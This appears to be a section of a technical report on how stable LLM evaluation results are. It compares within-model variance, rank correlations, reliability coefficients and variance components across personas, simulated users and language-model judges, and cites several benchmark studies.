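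An evaluator who only wants to choose the best model can measure top-1 agreement, the share of subset pairs in which the same model comes first. Top-k agreement is the number of models that appear in the top k on both subsets, divided by k. When prompts for Phi were ranked on 200 GSM8K questions, top-1 agreement was 0.20 but top-3 agreement was 0.77, so two seeds shared more than two of their three best prompts on average. A developer could have used that test to shortlist prompts, but it was too unreliable for picking the best one.

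As with ρ, the result depends on the method of comparison. Du and colleagues also report the share of seeds for which the most frequent winning prompt came first. For Phi this was two seeds out of five, or 40 per cent, twice the figure from comparing pairs of seeds. With five seeds, this share cannot fall below 20 per cent, because some prompt has to win at least once. For Mistral on 200 MMLU questions, a different prompt won with each seed, so the share was 20 per cent and the figure from comparing pairs was zero.

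Top-1 agreement treats all wrong choices alike, although choosing the wrong one of two almost equally good chatbots does little harm. Du and colleagues measured the effect of the choice more directly by choosing a prompt on four seeds and measuring its accuracy on the fifth. They compared the usual rule, which picks the prompt with the highest mean, with one that first subtracts a standard error from each mean to penalise prompts with erratic scores. The second rule raised accuracy in six of the 18 combinations, lowered it in four and made no difference in eight. Its biggest gain, from 22.8 to 31.2 per cent, came with Qwen on 50 GSM8K questions. They recommend the rule for noisy tests, but these results are too mixed to show that it would help in general.

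Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had already looked for a measure that focuses on the difficult comparisons, in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They worked with professional translators' ratings of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese machine translation systems. Many pairs of systems differed so much in quality that almost any study would rank them correctly. These easy pairs dominated the average τ and kept it within a narrow range, whether or not a study was well designed.

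Their alternative, stable ranking probability, starts from the pairs of models that differ significantly in one study. A second study confirms the first if it puts every one of those pairs in the same order, whether or not the differences are significant again. The stable ranking probability is the share of comparisons in which the second study confirms the first, with each pair of studies compared in both directions. In the four-model example, the swap between B and C would count against the evaluation only if one of the subsets had shown a significant difference between them.

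Riley and colleagues used stable ranking probability to compare ways of organising the ratings. For English–German, the probability roughly doubled when the same person rated every system's translation of a document, compared with assigning translations without restriction. They also tried about a dozen other measures, including average τ, and all led to the same recommendations. Average τ would therefore have worked as well for choosing between study designs, although its values were harder to tell apart.

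A study that finds no significant differences between models automatically passes under stable ranking probability, because it leaves nothing for a second study to contradict. An evaluation with five conversations per model could therefore get a nearly perfect result because it can hardly distinguish any of the models. Readers can notice this only if the number of significant differences is reported beside the probability.

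## When do the two measures disagree, and which should be preferred?

Average within-model variance and rank consistency come from the same table of scores but respond to different kinds of variation in it. A subset with many difficult personas may lower every model's score, which adds to the variance without changing the order. To separate this effect from the rest, write a model's score on one subset as

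x = μ + c + e

where μ is the model's true level, c is a shift that all models share on that subset, and e is an error specific to that model and subset. Assume that c and e are independent and average zero, and call their variances w and v.

Since μ stays the same from subset to subset, the within-model variance is w + v. The difference between two models on the same subset is

x₁ − x₂ = (μ₁ − μ₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

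The common shift cancels out, so w does not affect the ranking. The two model-specific errors remain, and the variance of their difference is 2v. Increasing v therefore raises within-model variance and makes the ranking less stable.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the better model's true lead is Δ. The probability that one subset puts the two models in the wrong order is

p = Φ(−Δ/√(2v))

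where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. Two subsets disagree about the pair when exactly one of them is wrong. If they share no conversations, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

The same rating variance can produce an unstable ranking or a very stable one, depending on how far apart the models' true scores are. In the earlier example of 100 conversations per subset, scores had a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2 points). If all of this is model-specific error, a model with a true lead of 0.2 points over another will score lower on 24 per cent of subsets, and two subsets will disagree on the order 36 per cent of the time. With a lead of 1.0 point, the order will be wrong on about one in 5,000 subsets.

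Real differences are often small compared with the noise in ratings. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had language models rate the same answers repeatedly and found a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, while the average ratings of closely matched answers differed by 0.19 to 0.36 points. According to the formula, an evaluator who rated each answer once would give the worse one a higher rating 34 to 41 per cent of the time.

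The shift cancels only if all models are scored on the same subset of personas. If each model gets its own random draw, the variance of the difference between two models' scores grows to 2(v + w). With v at 0.04 and w at 0.12, the chance of ranking two models 0.2 points apart in the wrong order rises from 24 to 36 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to a biased judge. Mishler shows in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* that the bias does not change the order of two agents if the judge's average error is the same for both. The argument fails if, for example, the judge gives extra credit for polish and one agent writes more polished answers. The bias then raises that agent's apparent true level, and drawing more subsets will not remove it.

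### Four combinations

The table applies the formula to a pair of models under four sets of conditions.

| Within-model variance (w + v) | Ranking | Lead Δ | Common shift w | Model-specific error v | Chance that two subsets disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.04) | Stable | 1.0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04% |
| Low (0.04) | Unstable | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 36% |
| High (0.54) | Stable | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04% |
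| High (0.54) | Unstable | 0.2 | 0 | 0.54 | 49% |

Evaluators hope for low variance and a stable ranking, which together indicate that the conversations produce little noise and the models differ clearly. When variance is low but the ranking is unstable, usually either the models are about equally good, like the four that scored near zero in Bloom's sycophancy test, or the test is so easy that they all score near the top.

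Scores can vary widely while the ranking stays stable if subsets differ in difficulty. In a test like VERA-MH, one random draw might contain far more high-risk personas than another and lower every chatbot's score. Drawing a fixed number of personas from each risk level would reduce w and make the scores more repeatable, but it would improve the ranking only if it also reduced v. The ranking can also be stable when scores don't shift together, if the models are far enough apart. With v at 0.54, a 5-point lead reverses in fewer than one in a million subsets.

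High variance with an unstable ranking suggests too few conversations, or models whose behaviour is erratic. Adding conversations helps here, because it reduces v.

Within-model variance alone can't distinguish the last two rows of the table, but an evaluator can estimate w and v separately. The evaluator first subtracts each model's mean from its scores, then averages the results for each subset across all models. This average estimates the subset's common shift, and subtracting it leaves the model-specific errors. To estimate v, the evaluator divides the sum of the squared errors by (m − 1)(K − 1), where m is the number of models and K is the number of subsets.

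In the four-model table from the earlier sections, the squares add up to 0.255, so the estimate of v is 0.255/6 = 0.0425. This is slightly more than the average within-model variance of 0.0375, so the table contains no evidence of a common shift, though three subsets are too few to rule one out.

### Two judges in CoMPASS

Changing the judge can also shift the scores of all models. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. A simulated user held 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. In most conversations, the user grew steadily more attached to or dependent on the chatbot, but in the control conversations it did not. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, rated every reply on several signals from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages attachment).

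The two judges ranked the eight models almost identically, with a ρ of 0.98. For eight models without ties, this means the rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models. But the judges' scores differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52 per cent of turns as 0, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2's average scores were 0.49 to 0.80 points higher, depending on the measure.

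On average, the two judges' ratings of the same conversation differed by a similar amount for every model, between 0.56 and 0.76 points. This nearly uniform shift still had a large effect on ratios. In Claude Sonnet 4's ratings, the worst model's score (0.987) was 7.1 times the best model's (0.139), but in GPT-5.2's ratings the ratio was only 2.4. Adding 0.6 points to both of Claude Sonnet 4's scores would reduce the ratio to 2.1 without changing the difference between the models.

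The shift was less uniform between types of conversation. GPT-5.2 rated the control conversations 0.92 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 did, compared with 0.66 points over all replies. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of an increasingly attached user by subtracting the control ratings, so a uniform shift would have cancelled out, but this one shrank the effects or reversed them. Of 24 tests of whether a particular kind of pressure made a particular model worse, 22 were significant with Claude Sonnet 4's ratings and 12 with GPT-5.2's. In seven tests, the two sets of ratings showed effects in opposite directions.

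Singh and colleagues therefore treat the order of the models as their robust finding and the sizes of the effects as specific to the judge. The order is less informative in places than a ρ of 0.98 suggests, since four of the 28 pairs of models did not differ significantly. Three models scored between 0.80 and 0.82, so their order could easily change in another run. In addition, the ρ in CoMPASS compares two judges' rankings from the same conversations, so it does not measure whether the order would hold across different conversations.

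### Design choices that affect the two measures differently

A coarser rating scale can reduce variance while making ties more common. Suppose a judge records only whether a conversation contained a dangerous reply, and the true rates for two chatbots are 1 and 2 per cent. Across subsets of 100 conversations, the standard deviations of their scores are just 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points, which looks very stable. Yet the two chatbots will tie on 21 per cent of subsets, and the more dangerous one will look safer on another 18 per cent.

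Rounding can also raise both variance and rank consistency, which makes the evaluation seem less stable by the first measure and more stable by the second. If the scores in the four-model table are rounded to whole points, A always scores 8 and B and C always score 7, so their variances fall to zero. D's scores of 5.0, 5.6 and 5.3 become 5, 6 and 5, which raises its variance from 0.09 to 0.33 and the average variance from 0.0375 to 0.083. Meanwhile, ρ rises from 0.90 to 1 because the rounded scores lose the information that separated B and C, which now tie on every subset.

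Harder conversations often increase the variance within models and also make the ranking more accurate. Suppose two models pass 98 and 96 per cent of easy conversations, but 70 and 50 per cent of hard ones. With 100 conversations each, the average variance is about eight times as high on the hard set. But the gap between the models grows from 2 points to 20, so the chance of ranking them in the wrong order falls from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. An evaluator who chose conversations to minimise within-model variance would pick the easy set. Stanford AIMS Lab warns of a related problem: once the strongest models pass nearly every item, a test can be unreliable for them even if its overall reliability is high.

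Adding similar models can lower ρ without making any score noisier. With four models spaced one point apart and v at 0.04, ρ is almost exactly 1. If we add six models that are all exactly as good as the second-best, the seven tied models will appear in random order on each subset. The expected ρ falls to 0.66, while the average within-model variance stays at 0.04. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) advises caution with ranking correlations when systems are closely matched.

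### The reliability coefficient

The reliability coefficient compares the noise with the differences that the evaluation is meant to detect. It is

between-model variance / (between-model variance + within-model variance)

and runs from 0, when all the variation is noise, to 1, when there is no noise. Statisticians call a ratio of this kind an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC.

In the four-model table, the models' means of 8.0, 7.2, 7.2 and 5.3 have a variance of 1.316. Some of that is noise, because each mean comes from only three subsets. Subtracting the within-model variance divided by three (0.0375/3) leaves a between-model variance of 1.303, so the coefficient is 1.303/(1.303 + 0.0375) = 0.97.

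That coefficient is excellent by the usual standards, yet B and C have the same mean and can't be told apart. It is high mainly because D is much worse than the rest. Without D the coefficient falls to 0.91, and for B and C alone the estimate is zero. The coefficient describes how well an evaluation separates a particular group of models on average, so, like ρ, it depends on which models are included.

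The two measures are closely related. Without a common shift, the coefficient is roughly the expected ordinary correlation between two subsets' scores, whereas ρ is the correlation between their ranks. If many models have true levels that follow a bell curve, a coefficient of r implies an expected ρ of (6/π) × arcsin(r/2), which is 0.97 when r is 0.97 and 0.48 when r is 0.5. With only four models, an r of 0.97 implies an expected ρ of 0.89, close to the 0.90 in the table.

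The coefficient can also be converted into score units. Multiplying the standard deviation of the observed scores by √(1 − r) gives what Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter calls the standard error of measurement. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and r is 0.90, the result is 1.58 points. In the four-model table it is 0.19 points, the square root of the average within-model variance. Readers can't make this conversion if a report gives only the coefficient, because they also need the standard deviation of the scores.

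Two versions of the ICC treat the common shift differently. The absolute-agreement version is the coefficient defined above, b/(b + w + v), where b is the between-model variance. It describes how well the scores repeat. The consistency version, b/(b + v), leaves out the shift and describes how well the differences between models repeat. With b at 1 and the variances from the third row of the table of combinations, absolute agreement is 0.65 and consistency is 0.96.

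*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports both consistency and absolute agreement between four language-model judges and clinical experts. The judges and experts rated replies that nine models and a human wrote to 1,000 mental-health messages. For empathy, consistency was between 0.84 and 0.91, but absolute agreement was only between 0.29 and 0.50 because the judges' ratings were 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the experts' on a five-point scale. These judges would probably rank the models by empathy much as the experts did, but their scores would be far too high to use with a pass mark set by experts.

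The judges overrated safety by only 0.1 to 0.25 points, yet consistency was between 0.26 and 0.69. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety may require expertise that language models lack. But the experts' safety scores for the nine models were all between 4.46 and 4.96. With so little variance between models, even small disagreements would have produced a low coefficient.

CoMPASS shows the same effect of a narrow range. The two judges' ratings correlated at ρ = 0.80 over all 800 conversations, but the average correlation within a single model was 0.47. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was only 0.28, even though the judges' ratings were closer together for this model than for most others. Nearly all of its conversations received low ratings, so there was little variation on which the judges could agree.

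Researchers also need to report whether a coefficient applies to single ratings or to averages. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on scientific tasks under many configurations, five times each. Among serious attempts, differences between configurations accounted for 46 per cent of the variance in scores, so a single run had a reliability of 0.46. Averaging five runs divides the within-configuration variance by five and raises the coefficient to about 0.81.

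### Variance and ICC together

Reporting both statistics helps show why an evaluation seems stable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported both for RubricsTree, a Google Research system that rates the answers of AI health assistants. The system selects the relevant items from a list of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria and has a judge check each one, instead of asking for an overall impression. They compared it with an existing method based on broad principles.

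Zhang and colleagues rated the same answers repeatedly under 19 conditions that differed in the judge model, its temperature, its instructions or the type of health question. The variance of an answer's score between runs was 0.002 to 0.005 with RubricsTree and 0.005 to 0.018 with the older method. If scores run from 0 to 1, the standard deviations are 0.04 to 0.07 for RubricsTree and 0.07 to 0.13 for the older method. RubricsTree also had the higher ICC in all 19 conditions.

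The rise in the ICC suggests that RubricsTree did not lower the variance simply by giving every answer nearly the same score, which would also have reduced the differences between answers. Another experiment provides more direct evidence. When Zhang and colleagues gave the assistants false health data, RubricsTree's scores fell by 65 to 72 per cent on average, while the older method's scores changed by about 3 per cent at most. Because the "between" variance in this study is between answers, the ICC shows that RubricsTree can repeatedly tell good answers from bad ones, but not whether it would rank several assistants consistently.

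### Which measure suits which decision

When a model has to reach a pass mark, its own within-model variance matters, including any common shift. If a chatbot's true level is 82, the pass mark is 80 and the standard deviation of its score is 2 points, it will fail 16 per cent of the time. *How Far Are We?* (2026), a comparison of language models with human experts in mathematical modelling, uses the absolute-agreement ICC because its scores are meant to be read as absolute values.

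A developer who tracks one model over time also needs the variance, but can avoid much of the common shift by running the old and new versions on the same personas with the same judge. If the developer instead compares the new version with the old version's published score, the shift remains because the scores come from different conversations. With w at 0.50 and v at 0.04, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.04 points when using the published score, and 0.28 when both versions are run on the same personas with the same judge and the shift affects them equally. Rank consistency is of little use here because, with only two versions, ρ is always 1 or −1 unless they tie.

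Someone choosing between models can ignore the common shift and should look at rankings, but the average ρ may be a poor guide. *DIAL* (2025) ranked four simulated users by how often people mistook their conversations for real ones. Rankings from resampled data had an average ρ of only 0.70 with the original ranking, but each of the top two systems stayed in first or second place in more than 80 per cent of the resamples, so the data were good enough for a shortlist of two. The misordering formula is often more useful than ρ for choosing between models because it applies to the particular models being compared and accounts for the gap between them.

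Noisy ratings can be adequate for choosing between versions of a system. Mishler tested automated evaluators on 25 versions of an AI agent for each of five tasks, with 50 runs per version. On the word game Wordle, the evaluator's ratings of single runs had a correlation of only 0.41 with the true results, but when both were averaged for each version, the correlation was 0.96. The evaluator picked the better of two versions 87 per cent of the time. Averaging was not enough on every task, as the figure was only 64 per cent on two of the others.

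Readers of a public leaderboard use it for all of these purposes, so its publisher should report both measures. Huang and colleagues conclude that one run of AgentPersonaBench can separate models that differ by a few points, since no model's pass rate had a standard deviation above 2.0 points over three runs. According to the misordering formula, two models that each have a standard deviation of 2 points must be about 4.7 points apart to reduce the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to 5 per cent. This calculation accounts only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. Readers can do the calculation with the variance and the scores, but not with ρ.

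It may also be worth reporting both measures every time. An evaluator can reduce variance by making the test too easy, and can raise ρ by adding a very weak model to the comparison. Neither change makes it easier to tell good models apart, and each would be easier to spot if both figures were reported. This takes little extra work, because both are calculated from the same table of scores.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend reporting an agent's accuracy together with its ICC and the variance of its results on repeated questions. They also argue that, when a developer considers replacing an agent, a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too. That rule can reject a clear improvement, because their ICC compares the variation between questions with the variation between repeated attempts at the same question.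 An agent that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 50 per cent and an ICC of 1. If its replacement solves the first half every time and the second half nine times out of ten, accuracy rises to 95 per cent but the ICC falls to 0.05, because the questions no longer differ much in difficulty.

Publishing the full table of subset scores would let readers avoid relying on any one statistic. For ten models and twenty subsets, the table has only 200 numbers. Readers could use it to calculate both measures, separate the shift common to all models from the error specific to each, and leave out models that don't matter to their decision.

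## Where does the variation come from?

A rating depends on which persona the evaluator drew, what the simulated user wrote, how the tested model replied, and how the judge scored the conversation. Within-model variance combines the variation from all four. To reduce it, an evaluator needs to know which source is largest. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that adding test items does nothing if the problem is disagreement between raters.

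Generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing, estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in ratings. It treats the personas, conversations and judgements in an evaluation as samples from all those the evaluator could have used, and gives each source its own variance, called a variance component. If the sources act independently, the components add up to the variance of a single rating.

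### A worked example

The method needs a crossed design, in which every model talks to every persona. Suppose three models each hold two conversations with each of three personas, and a judge rates them from 1 to 10:

| | Persona P | Persona Q | Persona R | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9, 7 | 7, 8 | 6, 5 | 7.0 |
| Model B | 8, 10 | 6, 5 | 3, 4 | 6.0 |
| Model C | 8, 6 | 3, 4 | 5, 4 | 5.0 |
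| Mean | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The two ratings in a cell differ even though the model and the persona are the same. For example, ratings of 9 and 7 have a variance of 2, and ratings of 7 and 8 have a variance of 0.5. The average variance over the nine cells is 1.0. This average is the residual, which contains all the chance variation in the user's wording, the model's replies and the judge's ratings.

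Some models also do better or worse with a particular persona than the model's and persona's averages suggest, an effect called an interaction. Model A's mean is 1 point above the overall mean and persona P's is 2 points above it, so their cell would average 9 without an interaction. It averages 8, a deviation of −1. The squares of the nine deviations add up to 6, and dividing by (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4 gives 1.5. Part of this is residual noise, because each cell mean comes from two conversations and so has a residual variance of 1.0/2 = 0.5. Subtracting that leaves an interaction variance of 1.0.

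The three persona means have a variance of 3.25. Each mean is an average over three models, so noise contributes a third of the 1.5, or 0.5, to that variance. Subtracting it leaves 2.75 for persona difficulty. The same subtraction reduces the variance of the model means from 1.0 to a between-model variance of 0.5.

To split the residual, the judge rates all 18 conversations again. If the variance between the two ratings of each conversation averages 0.4, the judge accounts for 0.4 of the residual and the course of the conversation for the other 0.6.

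| Source of within-model variance | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Persona difficulty, common to all models | 2.75 | 58% |
| Interaction between model and persona | 1.00 | 21% |
| Course of the conversation (user and model) | 0.60 | 13% |
| Judge's randomness | 0.40 | 8% |
| Total | 4.75 | 100% |

These components explain the common shift w and the model-specific error v from the previous section. With n personas and one conversation each, w is 2.75/n and v is 2.00/n. If all models talk to the same personas, more than half of the variance in this example has no effect on the ranking.

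An evaluator can also use the components to predict how another design would perform, which the theory calls a decision study. If each model holds r conversations with each of n personas, the variance of its score is

(2.75 + 1.00)/n + (0.60 + 0.40)/(nr)

The variance of the mean rating is 0.0475 for 100 conversations with 100 personas. It is 0.385, about eight times as much, for 100 conversations with only ten personas. Judging each conversation in the 100-persona case five times would lower the variance only to 0.0443.

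Three personas are far too few for a real study. If persona means follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent interval for their variance, estimated at 3.25, runs from 0.9 to 128. When a variance component is small, subtracting noise can make its estimate negative, and evaluators usually report that as zero. With only one conversation per cell, the interaction can't be separated from the residual.

### What each kind of repetition isolates

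Repeating the evaluation in different ways gives the same information. In the example, judging the stored conversations again would give a variance of 0.40, all from the judge. Re-running the conversations with the same personas would give 1.00, because it adds the randomness of the user and the model, and drawing new personas would give the full 4.75. Subtracting each total from the next gives the contributions of the conversation (0.60) and the personas (3.75).

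For a score from 100 conversations with different personas, the three standard deviations are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.22 points. An evaluator who only re-ran the same personas would therefore see less than half the spread expected with new personas.

None of these procedures separates the variation caused by the simulated user from the variation caused by the tested model. Each message responds to the one before, so a chance phrase from either side changes what the other writes. An evaluator can isolate the model's randomness for one turn by stopping a stored conversation at a user message and generating the reply several times. This is harder over a whole conversation, because the stored user messages soon stop making sense as responses to the new replies.

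*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both re-judging and re-running on the same evaluation. Gemini 3.8 Flash plays a patient in an online medical consultation, and the model under test plays a doctor who can open documents, order tests and write referrals. Language-model judges check the doctor's clinical decisions, consultation quality and tool use. A consultation passes only if it passes on all three.

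When the judges scored the same stored consultations from four models three times, the standard deviation of each model's overall pass rate was between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points. When five model configurations each held three new sets of consultations, it was between 0.2 and 1.8 points. Re-running should produce more variation than re-judging, because new consultations also need new judgements. Only two configurations were in both tests. The standard deviation for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose as expected, from 0.9 with re-judging to 1.3 with re-running, but for Claude Opus 5.5 at high reasoning effort it fell from 0.6 to 0.4. The two tests used slightly different sets of cases, but the fall is more likely to have occurred because three runs give very rough estimates.

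Averaged over the models in each test, the variance was 0.61 for re-judging and 1.31 for re-running, which suggests that the judges cause about half of the variation between runs. But with so few runs, the data are compatible with any share from about an eighth to all of it.

The verdicts on single consultations give a better estimate. Between 90.2 and 94.0 per cent of consultations received the same overall verdict all three times. For Claude Opus 5.5, the other 8.9 per cent split two to one. Three verdicts that split this way have a variance of 1/3, so the judges' variance averages 0.089/3 = 0.030. At a pass rate of 16.8 per cent, single verdicts have a total variance of 0.168 × 0.832 = 0.140, so the judges account for about 21 per cent of the total. The same calculation gives 21 to 33 per cent for the other three models.

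Zhu and colleagues call the aggregate results stable. That is fair for most comparisons, since overall pass rates range from 0.4 to 23.4 per cent, but less so near the top of the table. On the text-only cases, GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort scored 22.4 per cent in a single run, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, which averaged 21.1 per cent over three runs. GPT-6 Astra also averaged 21.1 per cent over three further runs.

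### Personas and simulated users

In *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*, Khedar, Eshita and colleagues at PayPal (2026) measured how much an AI agent's success depends on the simulated user's persona. They built eight types of user from 23 attributes, such as age, patience, digital literacy and frustration, and ran 49,331 conversations across 17 projects. The agent achieved the user's goal in 51.2 per cent of conversations with budget-conscious users and 67.0 per cent with the most cooperative type, a spread of 15.8 points.

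How much this spread affects stability depends on how the evaluator chooses personas. If each conversation uses one of the eight types at random, the type explains at most 3 per cent of the variance between single conversations. This is because eight success rates within a range of 15.8 points have a variance of at most about 0.007, while a yes-or-no outcome with a success rate near 60 per cent has a variance of 0.24. But an evaluation that used only budget-conscious users would score the agent about 16 points lower than one that used only the cooperative type, however many conversations it ran.

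The user's wording had a larger effect than the type of user. Khedar and colleagues compared direct opening messages with deliberately vague ones, such as a remark that something is wrong with an account. Vague openings lowered success by 17 points for tech-savvy users, 19 for budget-conscious users and 25 for error-prone users. They describe the effects of user type and wording as additive, but the gap between tech-savvy and error-prone users grew from 11 points with direct openings to 18 with vague ones, which suggests an interaction.

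These results concern how difficult different users are for an agent, so they do not show whether agents would keep the same rank order with different users. That depends on the interaction between model and persona. The personas also need checking against real people, since no human raters have assessed their realism.

The language model that plays the user is another possible source of variation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested how often chatbots behave like people, for instance by claiming to have had a childhood or expressing empathy. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models. To check how much the results depended on the model playing the user, the researchers repeated the test for two of the models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and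 GPT-4o as the user.

The four broad categories of behaviour stayed in the same order even though the frequencies of individual behaviours changed. Relationship-building came first each time, followed by claims of internal states such as emotions, claims of personhood, and claims of having a body. The order was also the same when GPT-4o talked to a user seeking emotional support and to a sceptical, challenging one. The chat with the user seeking support produced slightly more relationship-building, and the chat with the sceptical user produced slightly more first-person pronouns.

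This is weaker evidence of rank consistency than it may seem, because it concerns the order of behaviours within one model. Ibrahim and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4o and Mistral Large kept their order relative to each other, and they describe the tests as exploratory. They also do not test whether their results would hold on subsets of the 960 conversations. Swapping the user model shows how much the results depend on a choice that the evaluator normally makes once, rather than how much they vary with the random wording of a single simulated user.

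### Judges

Judges often give different verdicts when they assess the same answers again, especially when they have to choose between two similar ones. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one test, MT-Bench, the judge compares two-turn conversations with two models and picks the better model or declares a tie. The researchers measured agreement between a judge's runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3, all well below the customary threshold of 0.8. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61 per cent of cases.

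Much of this inconsistency cancels out in an average. On SummaC, a test of whether summaries are faithful to their sources, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79, but the standard deviation of the judges' overall accuracy between runs was only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

Judges are more consistent on some questions than others. Ibrahim and colleagues asked each of three judges three times whether a behaviour was present in a message, and each judge's three answers agreed in the vast majority of cases. They conclude that future users could ask each judge just once. But part of the agreement arises because most behaviours are rare, so the usual answer is "no".

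*The Coin Flip Judge?* examines how many repeats a single verdict needs. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The study used the majority verdict over the 50 trials as the reference and calculated how often fewer trials would reproduce it. A single trial did so 86.6 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent took 11 trials on average. Three trials were enough for the 14 easier questions, but even 50 were not enough for the 15 harder ones.

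An evaluator who only wants a model's average score does not need 11 judgements per conversation. The same study found a standard deviation of about 0.60 points in repeated ratings, which falls to about 0.06 when scores are averaged over 100 conversations. Repeated judging is more useful when a single verdict matters, for example when a developer investigates one conversation that the judge marked as dangerous.

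*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) is the strictest test of judge stability, and it also shows how much the result depends on what the judge has to distinguish. Zhu and Zhang set pass marks for their judges in advance and made 52,988 requests. They wanted to study whether a language model can tell from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem if the final answer will be right, but the judges failed the preliminary checks in both rounds.

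In the first round, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct, and the researchers ranked the solutions by these estimates. When they repeated the requests within the same session, the median Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was 0.40 over 31 groups of solutions, below the 0.90 needed to pass. The median change in the estimates themselves was only 0.007. The rankings were unstable because the solutions were nearly tied. In about 84 per cent of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, and in the median group, the two closest estimates differed by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

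In the second round, another judge ranked ten candidates at once. The researchers repeated 100 identical requests at least 24 hours later, and 78 returned exactly the same ranking, short of the 99 needed to pass. The resulting 0.78 is a share of identical rankings rather than a correlation, so it can't be compared with the 0.40 from the first round. It is also a strict measure, because swapping two adjacent candidates is enough to make a ranking count as different. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 of the 100 cases, and 98.6 per cent of all pairs of candidates kept their order.

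The day's delay made little difference. In a follow-up experiment, the median share of identical rankings was 80.5 per cent for repeats on the same day and 80.0 per cent for repeats on different days. Rankings were similarly unstable with four providers, whose same-day medians ranged from 74 to 88 per cent.

Most of this evidence concerns comparisons and rankings of similar answers, where a tiny change in the judge's assessment can reverse the result. Averages of separate ratings are less sensitive to such changes, and the re-judging results from TeleMedBench are a better guide to conversation-based evaluations. In those results, the judge still accounts for a fifth to a third of the variance in single verdicts.

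### Random error and constant bias

More conversations reduce a judge's random error but not an error that the judge makes every time. Suppose each rating is the true value plus a constant bias b and a random error with variance σ². Averaging n ratings reduces the random part to σ²/n and leaves b unchanged, so the typical size of the total error is

√(b² + σ²/n)

If the judge is 0.5 points too lenient and σ² is 4.75, as in the worked example, increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the score from 0.22 to 0.02 points. The evaluation then looks far more precise, but its typical error has only fallen from 0.55 to 0.50 points.

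Variance components don't reveal the bias either if there is only one judge. Stanford AIMS Lab extends the crossed design to several raters, adding components for how strict each rater is and how much each rater favours particular models. Estimating either component requires more than one judge. If the judge in the worked example gave model A an undeserved extra point, the true means would be 6, 6 and 5. Removing that point would lower the estimated between-model variance from 0.5 to below zero, so all the apparent evidence that the models differ would have come from the bias. The bias would also have raised the reliability coefficient.

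A second judge can expose such a bias, as in CoMPASS, but cannot show which judge is right. Averaging over several judges helps to the extent that their biases differ. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues used judges from three developers and counted a behaviour as present only if two of them found it.

Randomization can turn some constant biases into random error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer presented first on 21 of the 29 questions. Repeating the comparison in the same order would reproduce that bias, but choosing the order at random each time lets it average out.

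### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

As NAAIMES warned, some variation remains even at temperature 0, where a judge always picks the most probable next word. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, setting the temperature to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that went against the majority from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on one question still split evenly.

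The usual explanation is that servers batch requests from different users. The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change how it rounds the results. If two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then change too.

Zhu and Zhang tested this explanation by running an open-weight judge on their own server, with software designed to make results independent of the batch. Repeated rankings agreed 98.7 per cent of the time when the server was otherwise idle, but 89.3 per cent when it was handling eight other streams of requests. They also found a provider that rejected a temperature of 0 and accepted only 0.6.

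A rating can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. Suppose a judge at normal temperature would rate a conversation 6 on 60 per cent of readings and 8 on the other 40 per cent, for an average of 6.8. At temperature 0 it might give a 6 every time. Re-judging would then show no variance, although the rating is 0.8 points below the judge's average at normal temperature.

Haldar and Hockenmaier give weak evidence for their claim that switching off random sampling makes judges less accurate. Accuracy on SummaC fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation of the single runs. Taking the majority of three sampled verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

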